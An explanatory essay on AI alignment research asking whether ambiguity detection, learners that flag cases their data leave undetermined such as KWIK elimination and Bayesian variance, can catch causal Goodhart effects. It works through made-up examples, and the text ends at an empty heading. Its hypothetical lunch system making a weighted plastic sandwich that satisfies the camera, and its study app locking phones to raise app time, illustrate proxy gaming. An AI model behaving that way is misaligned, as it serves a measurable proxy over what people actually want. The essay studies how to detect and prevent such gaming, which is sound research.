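# Can Ambiguity Detection Catch Causal Goodhart Effects?

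## What are causal Goodhart effects and ambiguity detection?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to guide their actions. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 in a paper on monetary policy, and researchers have since applied it to public administration, education and machine learning. Every case involves a goal, which is what someone wants, and a proxy, which is easier to measure and has correlated with the goal in the past. A causal Goodhart effect is one kind of failure, in which someone acts to raise the proxy and succeeds, but the goal does not rise with it, either because the proxy never caused the goal or because the action itself broke the link between them.

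Ambiguity detection is a proposal from AI safety research. When a system uses examples to learn what people want, several different goals will usually fit them. Under the proposal, the system should notice this and stop or ask a person when those goals conflict in the case at hand.

Ambiguity detection is relevant to causal Goodhart effects because if a proxy and the goal moved together throughout the training data, "raise the proxy" and "raise the goal" both fit that data. A detector that identified this ambiguity before the system acted could give early warning of a causal Goodhart effect, though it is not obvious that it would.

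### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, named causal Goodhart effects in his 2017 forum post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The post distinguishes four mechanisms and illustrates each with basketball. A regressional effect arises because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Height helps a player, but a random seven-footer in his twenties will probably play worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches tall. An extremal effect arises when the proxy takes extreme values and its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. An adversarial effect arises when other people learn which proxy is in use and manipulate it for their own ends, as when hopeful players lie about their height.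 A causal effect arises when the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy may not change the goal.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a later forum post, argues that the regressional kind is not Goodhart's law, because selection does not make an already imperfect measure any worse. That objection does not apply to the causal kind, where the old correlation does stop holding.

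The basketball example illustrates causal Goodhart if its roles are swapped, so that height is the goal and basketball skill is the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players tend to be tall, and so takes up basketball. Practice improves their skill but doesn't make them taller.

### Observing and intervening

A scout who wants tall people can find them by picking skilled basketball players, but a short person cannot become tall by practicing basketball. Skill is a proxy for height because height is one of its causes, and it works as evidence of height when nobody has interfered with it. Once someone produces the skill through practice, it stops being evidence of height, because the practice would have worked on a person of any height.

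Statisticians write this in a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here, G is the goal and P is the proxy. E[G | P = p] is the average value of the goal among cases in which the proxy happens to equal p. E[G | do(P = p)] is the average value of the goal when someone sets the proxy to p from outside. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention, and records of variables that nobody set on purpose are called observational data.

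As a made-up example, suppose that height G and skill P, both measured in standard deviations from the population average, are linearly related with a correlation of 0.6, entirely because height helps skill. Among people whose skill happens to be two standard deviations above average, mean height is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above average, so E[G | P = 2] = 1.2. If we instead train randomly chosen people until they reach the same skill level, their mean height stays at the population average, so E[G | do(P = 2)] = 0. In a pure causal Goodhart effect, E[G | P = p] rises with p while E[G | do(P = p)] stays constant.

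Garrabrant turned this into a test for distinguishing causal Goodhart from the other three kinds. The causal effect disappears when one samples a case with a high proxy value instead of making the proxy high. His example of a safe procedure is choosing between algorithms by their scores on some test inputs. Choosing an algorithm doesn't change it, so its score remains evidence of how it will do on other inputs. Regressional error remains, because the winner was probably a little lucky. When selection isn't possible, he recommended using statistical methods to infer the causal structure and checking that the proxy causes the goal before trying to raise the proxy.

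This distinction is easy to overlook in formal work. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) represents optimising a proxy M as conditioning on M > m for increasingly large m, and studies how the goal's average value changes. Raising m only makes selection stricter, so by Garrabrant's test the model excludes causal Goodhart effects, however large m becomes. In *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025), Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call causality a central question in formalising the law.

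### Where the action lands

The year after the taxonomy, Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) divided causal Goodhart effects further, by where in a causal system someone intervenes. It includes three diagrams, each with a proxy P, a goal G and a third variable X.

The first case is an intervention on a shared cause, where X produces both proxy and goal (P ← X → G). Forcing X up to a high value should raise both P and G. But the correlation between them came entirely from variation in X, and X no longer varies, so only the chance error in each remains. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. After the teacher trains general test-taking skills, the students do well on both tests, but their results on one probably predict their results on the other less well. The students may be no worse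 off, but problems arise if the teacher keeps pushing or selecting by a score that has lost much of its connection with what it used to indicate.

In the diagram for an intermediary, X lies on the path from goal to proxy (G → X → P). Suppose that height (G) gets a teenager onto the school basketball team, and that the team's practice hours (X) build skill (P). A short teenager who arranges the same practice hours has intervened on X, which raises skill but does not change height. Among people who all practise the same number of hours, skill no longer carries any information about height.

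In metric manipulation, the crudest case, someone sets P directly and changes nothing else, as when a teacher alters the grades. The earlier relationship between the goal and X makes no difference. If the teacher alters only some of the grades, the rest are still informative, so the measure as a whole loses only some of its usefulness.

The diagrams differ in what happens to the goal. Manipulating the metric or the intermediary fails immediately, because the proxy changes but the goal does not. Intervening on a shared cause can raise the goal the first time and fail only later, when someone still relies on the proxy. An alarm triggered by every broken correlation would therefore flag some actions that were good ideas.

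Manheim and Garrabrant also consider cases in which someone has the wrong causal diagram but only selects. For example, a person might think the proxy and goal are directly linked when a shared cause drives both. If that person only picks cases with a high proxy value, the mistake can add regressional or extremal error, but it cannot produce a causal effect. The 2017 post and the 2018 paper agree that there is no causal Goodhart effect without an intervention.

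### A misread correlation or a broken one

The two sources agree less on what goes wrong when someone intervenes. In the 2017 post, the proxy never caused the goal, and the person who acts on the correlation has misread it. Someone who plays basketball to get taller wrongly believes that playing adds height. In the 2018 paper, the action itself changes the relationship, and Manheim and Garrabrant write that this "does not require any uncertainty" or any mistake about how the variables are related. Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills. The model may be perfectly accurate for the existing landscape, but building enough windmills in one area slows the wind, and the relationship the model captured no longer holds.

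The wording varies, though. Later in the same paper, Manheim and Garrabrant attribute causal effects to "mistaken or missing understanding of causal effects, or simple lack of foresight". In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim makes the stronger claim that causal Goodhart is "always a mistake of understanding". He reserves the name for actions that change the causal structure, such as removing a bird that eats crops but also eats other pests. He excludes wrong causal models that lead only to regressional or extremal error.

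These statements fit together better if we separate the change in the correlation from the loss. Building the windmills changes the correlation between wind speed and location, whether or not the builder expects it. The builder loses money only if they planned as though the correlation would stay the same. A builder who predicted that the windmills would slow the wind would space them out and lose little. So the correlation can break even when everyone expects it to, but the goal suffers unexpectedly only when someone fails to predict the break.

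"Causal Goodhart effect" here covers both misread correlations and broken ones, but a detector needs to do different things to catch each. When someone misreads a correlation, the past data are already ambiguous. A table of heights and basketball skills fits the idea that basketball makes people tall about as well as the idea that tall people play better. The windmill builder's past data may have no such ambiguity, but the builder lacks a forecast of how the windmills will affect the wind.

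Garrabrant and Manheim also differed over how much this matters for AI. In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example. He wrote that most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where the problem arises, and that the error was easy to avoid when they did. Manheim thought people had been preventing the error, because designers use their own causal knowledge to choose which actions a system may take. He expected causal mistakes to appear once systems were fully deployed and free to choose their methods, not in limited tests beforehand.

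### The proposal to notice ambiguity

Ambiguity detection developed separately, from the problem of telling a machine what people value. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from MIRI, assumed that nobody can write out human intentions in full. A system would have to learn them from labelled examples, as image classifiers learn to recognise cats. But more than one rule can fit the same examples. A training set might label many scenes of happy people as good and many of needless suffering as bad, and the simplest rule that fits could be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good. A system following that rule might fill the world with animatronic figures. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that finds the dimensions about which its training data give no information and asks its operators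 about them, by generating new cases that resemble the old ones except along the doubtful dimension. They listed this as an open technical problem called "ambiguity identification".

In a well-known machine learning story retold in *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), researchers trained a classifier to distinguish photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. It did extremely well, even on photographs held back from training, but did badly on new ones. The photographer had shot the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, so the classifier had learned to recognise brightness. Soares argued that the same mistake could be dangerous and hard to notice when a system is learning values.

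He also saw a practical obstacle. Training data leave countless dimensions unspecified, and most of them don't matter to anyone. A system might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and differences in elevation, and not ask whether the happy figures need brains until well after the programmers had lost interest. The system therefore needs some idea of which ambiguities people would care about, as well as a way to find them.

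In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues called the problem inductive ambiguity identification, a name they credited to Soares and Fallenstein. They defined it more precisely as the problem of training a system to detect and report cases that its training data leave badly under-determined. In their example, a network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but every Soviet tank in the training data appears in sunshine. They want a classifier that recognises that it has never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and asks about such cases. They connected this with existing methods, including "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner gives an answer only where its remaining hypotheses agree.

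Having a system query its user is an old idea in machine learning, but *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, explains why ordinary querying may not be enough. Suppose a system trained to recognize tanks has settled on brightness, the simplest concept available, and queries its user to locate the exact boundary. It might show images of random pixels at medium brightness. The user correctly labels them all "not tanks", and the system learns that only very bright pictures count, which reinforces its mistake. It needed to detect that the training set was consistent with more than one concept.

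### Whether the tank story happened

The tank story is probably not true. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman looked for its source and found that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had called it a "legend" in a 1992 article. A book by Hubert Dreyfus from the same year told it almost word for word without that qualification. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a much longer investigation, collects dozens of versions that disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and the telltale feature. The AI safety papers by Soares and by Taylor's group both cite the 1992 article, but in that article the tanks stand in the sun and the empty woods under cloud, the reverse of Soares's account, and nobody compares Soviet tanks with American ones.

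The most likely origin of the tank story is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. The talk was about a network that could detect tanks, and Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* links this to work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a tank-recognition system in 1964. Their image processing seems to have removed overall brightness, so Fredkin's suspicion may well have been wrong in their case, but the army classified the final reports and no public rebuttal followed.

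This type of error is still real. Taylor and colleagues repeat an account from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory once trained a classifier to identify insects on microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate because different insects had been put on slides on different days, and the size of the air bubbles varied with the day. This too is an anecdote, but Dietterich was describing his own laboratory's work.

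### From classifying to acting

Neither the tank classifier nor the insect classifier could produce a causal Goodhart effect, because they only classified pictures and could not alter the light or the bubbles. The effect becomes possible when a system can act on what it has learned. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that is supposed to make sure a person gets lunch. Its trainers place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good. Suppose the system could make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. The training data do not distinguish this strategy from providing food. In the terms of the 2018 diagrams, the fake sandwich is metric manipulation. For ambiguity detection, it is a case on which two goal hypotheses, "food in the room" and "readings that look like food", give different labels.

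In the discussion under Manheim's 2018 post, one commenter hoped for an AI that understands the potential for causal Goodhart effects and acts conservatively when the risk is high. Someone, evidently Manheim, replied that an AI might avoid the problem by identifying the areas where it does not understand causality and taking extra care there. This is close to ambiguity detection, but Soares, Fallenstein and Taylor's group were concerned mainly with uncertainty about what people want, while Manheim was concerned mainly with uncertainty about what an action will do. A system could consider both lunch hypotheses and still predict that its next action will serve them equally well, so a system that detects rival goals may not detect that its next action will separate the proxy from the goal.

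## How does a learner notice that more than one goal fits its data?

Soares and Fallenstein listed ambiguity identification as an open problem in 2014, but a method for a simplified version of it already existed. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a framework, usually called KWIK, in which a learner must either predict correctly or output ⊥, meaning "I don't know". The three came to this from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and observing the results, and they wanted to separate the predictions that a program's data supported from its guesses.

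### Elimination

The simplest useful KWIK algorithm works on a finite list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a label to every possible case. The learner removes every hypothesis that contradicts the data so far. When a new case arrives, the learner compares the labels that the remaining hypotheses assign to it. If all the labels match, the learner outputs that label, and an agent acts on it. If any two differ, the learner outputs ⊥ to flag the case. A person then supplies the true label, and the learner removes every hypothesis that assigned a different one.

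As a made-up example, take the lunch system from the previous section. Its trainers have shown it sandwiches labelled good and hammers labelled bad. Four goal hypotheses fit these labels: an object is good if it is real food, if it looks like food on camera, if it weighs about as much as a sandwich, or if it both looks like food and weighs about that much. Five new objects then arrive one at a time, and the person answers "bad" each time the system flags one.

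| New object | Real food | Looks right | Weighs right | Looks and weighs right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another sandwich | good | good | good | good | good |
| A brick | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| A phone as heavy as a sandwich | bad | bad | good | bad | flag |
| A light plastic sandwich | bad | good | struck off | bad | flag |
| A weighted plastic sandwich | bad | struck off | struck off | good | flag |

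After three flags, only "real food" remains, and the learner never flags again. Four hypotheses can lead to at most three flags, whatever the objects and their order. The learner flags an object only when the remaining hypotheses assign it at least two different labels. Only one of those labels can be correct, so every flag removes at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis always survives, so a list of k hypotheses can lead to at most k − 1 flags.

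That is the worst case, and a better order of examples would require fewer answers. If the weighted plastic sandwich had come first, "real food" would have classified it differently from the other three hypotheses, and a single answer would have ruled out all three.

The bound depends on the number of hypotheses, not on the number of situations. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one unknown patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another unknown patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorised outcomes might have to flag every one. But there are only 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so a learner that eliminates hypotheses needs at most 89 flags.

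The learner also doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis before it can answer. In another of their examples, the learner must predict the distance from any point on a plane to a hidden point. Two measured distances usually leave two candidate positions, which mirror each other across the line through the measured points. The learner flags a new point only if its distances to the two candidates differ. For any point on that line the distances are equal, so the learner answers without knowing which candidate is right.

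### Best guesses and flags

Most learning systems keep a single best guess instead of a list, and Li and colleagues show how this can go wrong once a system acts. An agent travels repeatedly between two points by one of three routes, which cost 12, 13 and 14. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three numbers that describe it, and the agent doesn't know the weights. It tries the 13 route first and learns that a [1, 1, 1] stretch costs 3 and a [1, 0, 0] stretch costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit this perfectly, so the agent estimates that both of the other routes cost 14. It therefore keeps taking the 13 route and never discovers that one of the others costs 12.

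A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. Whatever the weights, a [0, 1, 1] stretch costs as much as a [1, 1, 1] stretch minus a [1, 0, 0] stretch, so it must cost 2. The learner can then calculate that the highest-cost route costs 14. But the lowest-cost route includes a [0, 0, 1] stretch, which no combination of the observed stretches can produce, so the learner flags it. Although infinitely many weights are possible, the learner never needs more than three flags when there are three unknown weights and the costs are exact.

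The agent then provisionally assigns the unknown stretch a cost of zero, which encourages it to explore there. This is the opposite of the response in the AI safety proposal. KWIK itself doesn't specify how to respond to a flag. An agent on a road network can safely explore, but an agent unsure whether people want real food or convincing plastic should stop and ask.

### What KWIK assumes about its inputs

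In the full definition, the learner and its environment both know the set of hypotheses H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks a true hypothesis h* from H and then presents inputs one at a time. Any answer the learner gives must lie within ε of h*(x), the correct output for input x. A single answer outside that margin fails the entire run, and the probability of a failed run must not exceed δ. The number of flags must also stay below a fixed bound.

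KWIK does not require i.i.d. inputs, meaning inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Under the 2008 paper's definition, the environment selects every input "adversarially", so the guarantee must hold for the worst possible sequence. Taylor and colleagues also write that KWIK relaxes the i.i.d. assumption, although *Ambiguity Detection*, a forum post that proposes a more cautious kind of classifier, objects that KWIK makes it. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum likewise let an adversary choose the examples in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) adds that KWIK can handle inputs that depend on one another in complicated ways. When labels are noisy, the independence assumption applies to the errors in the labels, not to the inputs.

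This is the framework's most attractive feature for dealing with Goodhart effects. An agent that pushes on a proxy changes which situations it meets, so a guarantee that held only for situations resembling the training data would no longer apply. Conformal prediction, another technique that Taylor and colleagues discuss, has that weakness. It outputs a set of plausible labels that contains the true one about, say, 95% of the time, but only under an assumption slightly weaker than i.i.d. data. Even when the assumption holds, a 5% error rate is far too high if a single error could be disastrous.

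### Truthful labels

Elimination also relies on the person's answers being correct, since a single label can permanently rule out a hypothesis. In the lunch example, someone fooled by the weighted plastic sandwich would label it good, and the learner would discard "real food".

KWIK can handle random errors, but it needs more flags to do so. Suppose a person answers the same question "good" with some unknown probability, and the learner must estimate that probability to within ε. Li and colleagues show that (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) flags are enough. For an estimate within 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that is 185 flags, compared with one if the answer were exact. The calculation works because independent errors average out. If the same fake fools the person every time, the person makes the same error 185 times and the learner becomes confident of the wrong answer.

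### The cost of never being wrong

The bound of k − 1 flags is large when there are many hypotheses. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe each case and that exactly one combination of them is positive. There are then 2²⁰ hypotheses, one per combination. A KWIK learner can't rule out that the next unfamiliar combination is the positive one, so it has to flag each new combination until the positive one turns up, which could take 1,048,575 flags. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* calls the demand for absolute certainty "excessively strong" for this reason.

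A learner that may make one mistake does far better here. It answers "negative" every time until it is wrong once, and never needs a flag. Sayedi and colleagues generalized this trade-off between mistakes and flags. Their learner counts how many hypotheses support each label and goes with the majority if the minority is smaller than the square root of the original number of hypotheses. Otherwise it flags, and the answer removes at least that many hypotheses. If the majority is wrong, only the small minority is left, and the learner can use ordinary elimination from there. A refined version needs about √(2k) flags for k hypotheses. With 5,000 hypotheses, accepting one mistake cuts the worst case from 4,999 flags to about 100. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) extended this work to infinite sets of hypotheses.

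Whether one mistake is acceptable depends on its consequences. If the only positive combination causes a disaster, the learner that always answers "negative" avoids asking a million questions but gets that combination wrong.

Computing time also limits KWIK. Plain elimination checks every hypothesis against every new case, which is impractical with 2²⁰ hypotheses, and each extra feature doubles that number. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that researchers had efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables, and neural networks are far more complex than these.

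### When the true goal is not on the list

These accuracy guarantees all assume realizability, which means that the true hypothesis is in H. If "real food" were removed from the lunch system's list, the other three hypotheses would all label the weighted plastic sandwich good, and the learner would serve it without a flag.

The learner may never find out that the right goal is missing from its list. In the 2008 protocol it receives a label only after a flag, so it learns nothing from a confident wrong answer. If the only labels are "good" and "bad", its list can't run out either. It flags a case only when at least one hypothesis supports each label, so some hypothesis survives whichever answer the person gives. Li and colleagues require the bound on flags to hold even when the truth is missing from H, although the answers may then be wrong. The flags therefore stop within that bound whether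 or not H contains the right goal, and their absence is no sign that the learner has found it. Sayedi and colleagues use a protocol that reveals the true label after every prediction, so the learner would discover its error, but only after serving the plastic.

Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the definition so that the best available hypothesis may be somewhat wrong. An efficient learner of this kind can still be used to build an efficient reinforcement learner, but they found that learning can be "substantially slower" even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when every hypothesis is linear. In the exact, realizable case, one label per dimension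 is enough, so 20 dimensions need only 20 labels. If each extra dimension doubled the number of labels, 20 dimensions would need about a million.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) allows some mistakes instead. It assigns penalties to mistakes and abstentions, and treats KWIK as the special case in which the penalty for a mistake is infinite. It can then drop the realizability assumption and bound the learner's regret, which is how much worse the learner does than the best strategy in some comparison set. That standard is reasonable for routine decisions, but a learner with low average regret can still get a particular dangerous case wrong without flagging it.

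Adding more hypotheses makes it more likely that the list includes the true one, but also raises the number of possible flags. For example, a list that includes "real food, but only on weekdays" will produce a flag on the first Saturday. So Soares's worry about endless questions over wind patterns remains, and someone still has to decide which distinctions the list should include.

### Weighing hypotheses instead of eliminating them

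A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a weight, its probability given the data, and updates the weights as labels arrive. Let w be the weight of a hypothesis, and let v be the label it predicts for the new case, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The weighted average p = Σwv is the learner's probability that the case is good. The variance of the predicted labels is Σw(v − p)², which equals p(1 − p) because each label is 0 or 1. It is zero when all the weight is on hypotheses that predict the same label, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the weight is split evenly between the two labels. The learner flags the case when the variance exceeds a threshold.

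This is less strict than elimination, because an outlandish hypothesis with a tiny weight no longer triggers a question. But the correct hypothesis can also have too little weight to trigger one. Suppose the lunch system gives "real food" a weight of 0.04 and each of its three rivals 0.32. For the weighted plastic sandwich, p is 0.96 and the spread is about 0.038. With a threshold of 0.05, the system serves the plastic sandwich, whereas elimination would have flagged it. Such weights are plausible because learners commonly favour simple hypotheses, and "looks right on camera" is simpler to express in terms of sensor data than "is food".

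*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) describes a Bayesian learner that does meet the KWIK conditions. It starts with equal weights on K hypotheses and predicts with their weighted mixture when the mixture's estimated error is at most ε. Otherwise, it flags that it doesn't know. The proof again holds only if one of the K hypotheses is true.

Taylor and colleagues saw promise in the Bayesian approach if the model has the right variables, but thought this would be hard to arrange in practice. For example, a tank classifier with a variable for how far light levels matter would automatically become unsure about a tank in unfamiliar light. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk, gives a more basic reason to doubt realizability, which is that a system's hypotheses have to fit inside the system and the universe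 is too large to. It proposes a weaker condition, a "grain of truth". If P is the unknown correct prior over ways of labelling the inputs, the system's own prior Q must satisfy Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every labelling f. With k = 10, a labelling with probability 0.5 under P must have probability at least 0.05 under Q. Early results from this unfinished work suggested that a system meeting the condition could perform well and avoid catastrophes in at least some settings.

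### From labels to goals

A goal hypothesis for an agent is a reward function, which scores outcomes. In *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (2020), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent that has learned to go through a maze to a red door, the only red object there. The agent then finds itself in a maze where the only door is blue and the only red thing is a window. Its training fits at least three goals: reach a red door, reach a door, or reach something red.

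The data also fits three less obvious goals, in which the agent earns a reward for every turn it spends beside a red door, any door or any red object. Every training run ended as soon as the agent reached the door, so the agent never learned whether the reward was for arriving or for being there. Nobody would find this ambiguity by looking at pictures of doors, because it comes from how the trainers ended each run.

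The new maze has no red door, so nothing the agent does can satisfy the two red-door goals, and they don't affect its choice. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" have different destinations, but the agent can visit both, in an order that depends on the layout and on which goal is more likely. If the run continues after that, only the goals about staying still matter, and these conflict because the agent can't stand by the door and by the window at the same time.

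A detector for agents therefore has to compare plans as well as labels. Two goals may score the blue door differently, yet a plan that visits both the door and the window may satisfy both. Flagging ambiguity is most useful when no available plan satisfies every goal that is still plausible. The learner also has to put the goals' scores on a common scale before measuring how much they differ, because doubling every reward in a function changes the scores without changing which plan is best. Armstrong would have the agent ask for clarification if it could, and give up something to get the answer.

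### Refining one idea or noticing another

Armstrong could list the rival goals because he had thought of them. The Arbital entry on ambiguous inductions covers the case where nobody has thought of them. Its tank classifier's queries about medium brightness helped locate the boundary of one concept, but the classifier needed to detect that the user might have meant another. A person looking at the same photographs might see that the labels could refer to tanks, sunny days or bright pictures, and ask which was meant. If words weren't enough, the person could make new pictures to distinguish the three.

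KWIK does not enforce this distinction. Suppose every hypothesis on a learner's list has the form "it is a tank if the picture is brighter than t", with 100 possible values of t. The learner follows KWIK's rules, flags pictures of medium brightness, and identifies t after at most 99 answers. It still labels a very bright photograph of empty woods a tank without flagging it, as it would have done before its first question, because all 100 hypotheses agree on it.

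The union algorithm of Li and colleagues comes closer to what the entry requires. It runs a separate KWIK learner for each family of hypotheses and flags an input when any learner is uncertain or when two confident predictions differ. In their example, the output is the distance from a hidden point on a number line in one family and follows a straight line in the other. Both learners receive the same two data points, in which an input of 2 gives 2 and an input of 8 gives 4. Only one hypothesis in each family fits this data, a hidden point at 4 and a line with a slope of 1/3. For an input of 1, these hypotheses predict 3 and 5/3, so the algorithm flags it. The true answer is 3, so the algorithm drops the straight-line learner.

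This kind of flag is about which idea is right, and neither learner could have raised it alone. The designers still had to supply both families in advance. Later work tries to ease this limitation by training several neural networks on the same data and pushing them to differ.

### What the detectors compare

Elimination, posterior spread and the union algorithm all start from a description of a situation. Each hypothesis turns that description into a label or a score, and the learner checks how much the results differ. Taylor and colleagues also mention a design that would replace separate hypotheses with one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible queries, but its uncertainty would still be about the answers to queries that already describe a case. A classifier can use the photograph as its description, but an agent deciding whether to make and serve an object needs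 a forecast of what will end up on the plate, which none of these methods supplies.

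## Why does the detector stay silent without a causal model?

The lunch system can flag a weighted plastic sandwich already in front of it, but it may not flag a plan to make one. Every object in its training data that looked and weighed like a sandwich was food. If it forecasts from that pattern, it will predict that the plan produces food. The goal hypotheses "real food" and "looks and weighs right" both label food good, so the system sees no conflict and makes the plastic sandwich without a flag, even though "real food" is the correct goal.

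### One correlation, three causal structures

Suppose an AI system runs a study app for a school. P is the time a student spends on the app and G is how much the student knows, both in standard deviations from the average. Both are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8. The table gives three causal structures that could produce this correlation. M is the student's motivation, which nobody records, and "noise" is everything else that affects a variable.

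| Structure | How the values arise | Average G when P happens to be 2 | Average G after do(P = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| App use teaches (P → G) | G = 0.8P + noise | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Knowledge encourages use (G → P) | P = 0.8G + noise | 1.6 | 0 |
| Motivation drives both (P ← M → G) | P = 0.894M + noise; G = 0.894M + separate noise | 1.6 | 0 |

In each structure, the noise has just enough variance to give P and G a variance of 1 each. When two variables are jointly normal, their averages, variances and correlation determine their joint distribution, so all three structures generate the same distribution of data. No test on past records of P and G can tell the structures apart, however many students the records cover.

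The structures give different results once the system acts. Suppose it locks each student's phone until their app time reaches P = 2. To calculate the effect, we replace the equation that normally determines P with P = 2. If app use teaches, the equation for G still contains P, so average knowledge becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If knowledge encourages use, the replaced equation was the only link between the two variables, so average knowledge stays at 0. If motivation drives both, average knowledge also stays at 0 because the lock doesn't change anyone's motivation.

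How the system raises P also matters. If motivation drives both variables and the system raises motivation itself to 2.24, app time and knowledge both rise to an average of 2. The forecast for knowledge from the observed correlation is still 1.6, which is too low in this case and too high when the system raises app time without changing motivation.

### Two goals and one forecast

Suppose the system learned its goal from examples that its trainers labelled good, all of them students with high app time and high knowledge. The goal hypotheses "raise app time" and "raise knowledge" both fit these examples. The lock annoys students, which lowers its value by 0.5 under either goal, so the lock is worthwhile under a given goal only if its forecast gain exceeds 0.5.

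| Goal | Forecast based on | Predicted P | Predicted G | "Raise app time" | "Raise knowledge" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Observed correlation | 2 | 1.6 | lock | lock | no flag |
| Uncertain | App use teaches | 2 | 1.6 | lock | lock | no flag |
| Uncertain | Knowledge encourages use, or motivation drives both | 2 | 0 | lock | don't lock | flag |
| Known to be knowledge | Observed correlation | 2 | 1.6 | ruled out | lock | no flag |
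| Known to be knowledge | All three structures | 2 | 1.6 or 0 | ruled out | lock or don't lock | flag, if the system compares structures |

A system that forecasts from the observed correlation never flags the lock. If app use teaches, that is correct, because the lock serves both goals. But the system also wouldn't flag it if the lock taught nobody anything. To expose the disagreement between the goals, its forecast has to separate P from G, which requires accounting for what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

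The system's ordinary statistical uncertainty doesn't help. Among students who happen to be at P = 2, knowledge has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so a system that treats a locked student as one of them estimates about a 3% chance of a gain below 0.5. If motivation drives both variables, a locked student's knowledge has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of ending up below 0.5 is about 69%. More data makes the system more confident but no more accurate about the lock's effect. The standard error of the estimated slope of 0.8 falls from about 0.06 with 100 students to about 0.006 with 10,000, but neither figure measures uncertainty about that effect.

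The system also might not detect that the situation is unfamiliar. About one student in 44 has a P (time on the app) above 2, so the records contain plenty of similar cases. If the system describes students only by P and G, a locked student looks like an unusually keen one. The lock stands out only if the description includes why P is high.

### A second kind of ambiguity

In the last two rows of the table, the goal is unambiguous. The trainers have told the system that they want knowledge, but it can still cause a Goodhart effect because it doesn't know whether using the app increases knowledge. A list of goals doesn't represent this uncertainty about the world. The system also needs a list of causal hypotheses, and it has to compare what they predict about the action it is considering.

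The system can't make this comparison if it averages the causal hypotheses into a single forecast. If it gives each structure a weight of one third, its average forecast for knowledge is 1.6 ÷ 3, or about 0.53, which is just over the 0.5 needed to justify the lock. Both goal hypotheses then support the lock, so the system doesn't flag it, even though it assigns a probability of two thirds to the lock achieving nothing. That may be a reasonable gamble for a phone lock, but if an action can't be undone, someone would probably want to know that the favourable forecast depends on one structure out of three.

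*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick et al., 2026) describes a procedure that makes this comparison directly. It keeps every candidate causal model that fits the observations, then searches the interventions within a cost limit for one where two candidates predict different results. If it finds none, the candidates agree about everything the system is allowed to do. In the app example, "knowledge encourages use" and "motivation drives both" both predict that the lock will leave knowledge at 0, so a system deciding only about the lock doesn't have to choose between them. The procedure resembles elimination over goals, with causal models in place of goals and interventions in place of objects.

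The search can take a lot of computation. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a distinguishing intervention exists within a given budget is NP-complete, even when each variable has only two values and at most two direct causes, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes tractable if each intervention may set only a small, fixed number of variables.

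Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, add two structures to these three, feedback and selection. In feedback, each variable affects the other. In selection, the way someone collected the data creates the correlation. Their example of selection is a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. Among those cars, the ones with a working battery are much more likely to have a broken starter. Neither part affects the other, so draining the batteries would not protect the starters.

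### Measuring more variables

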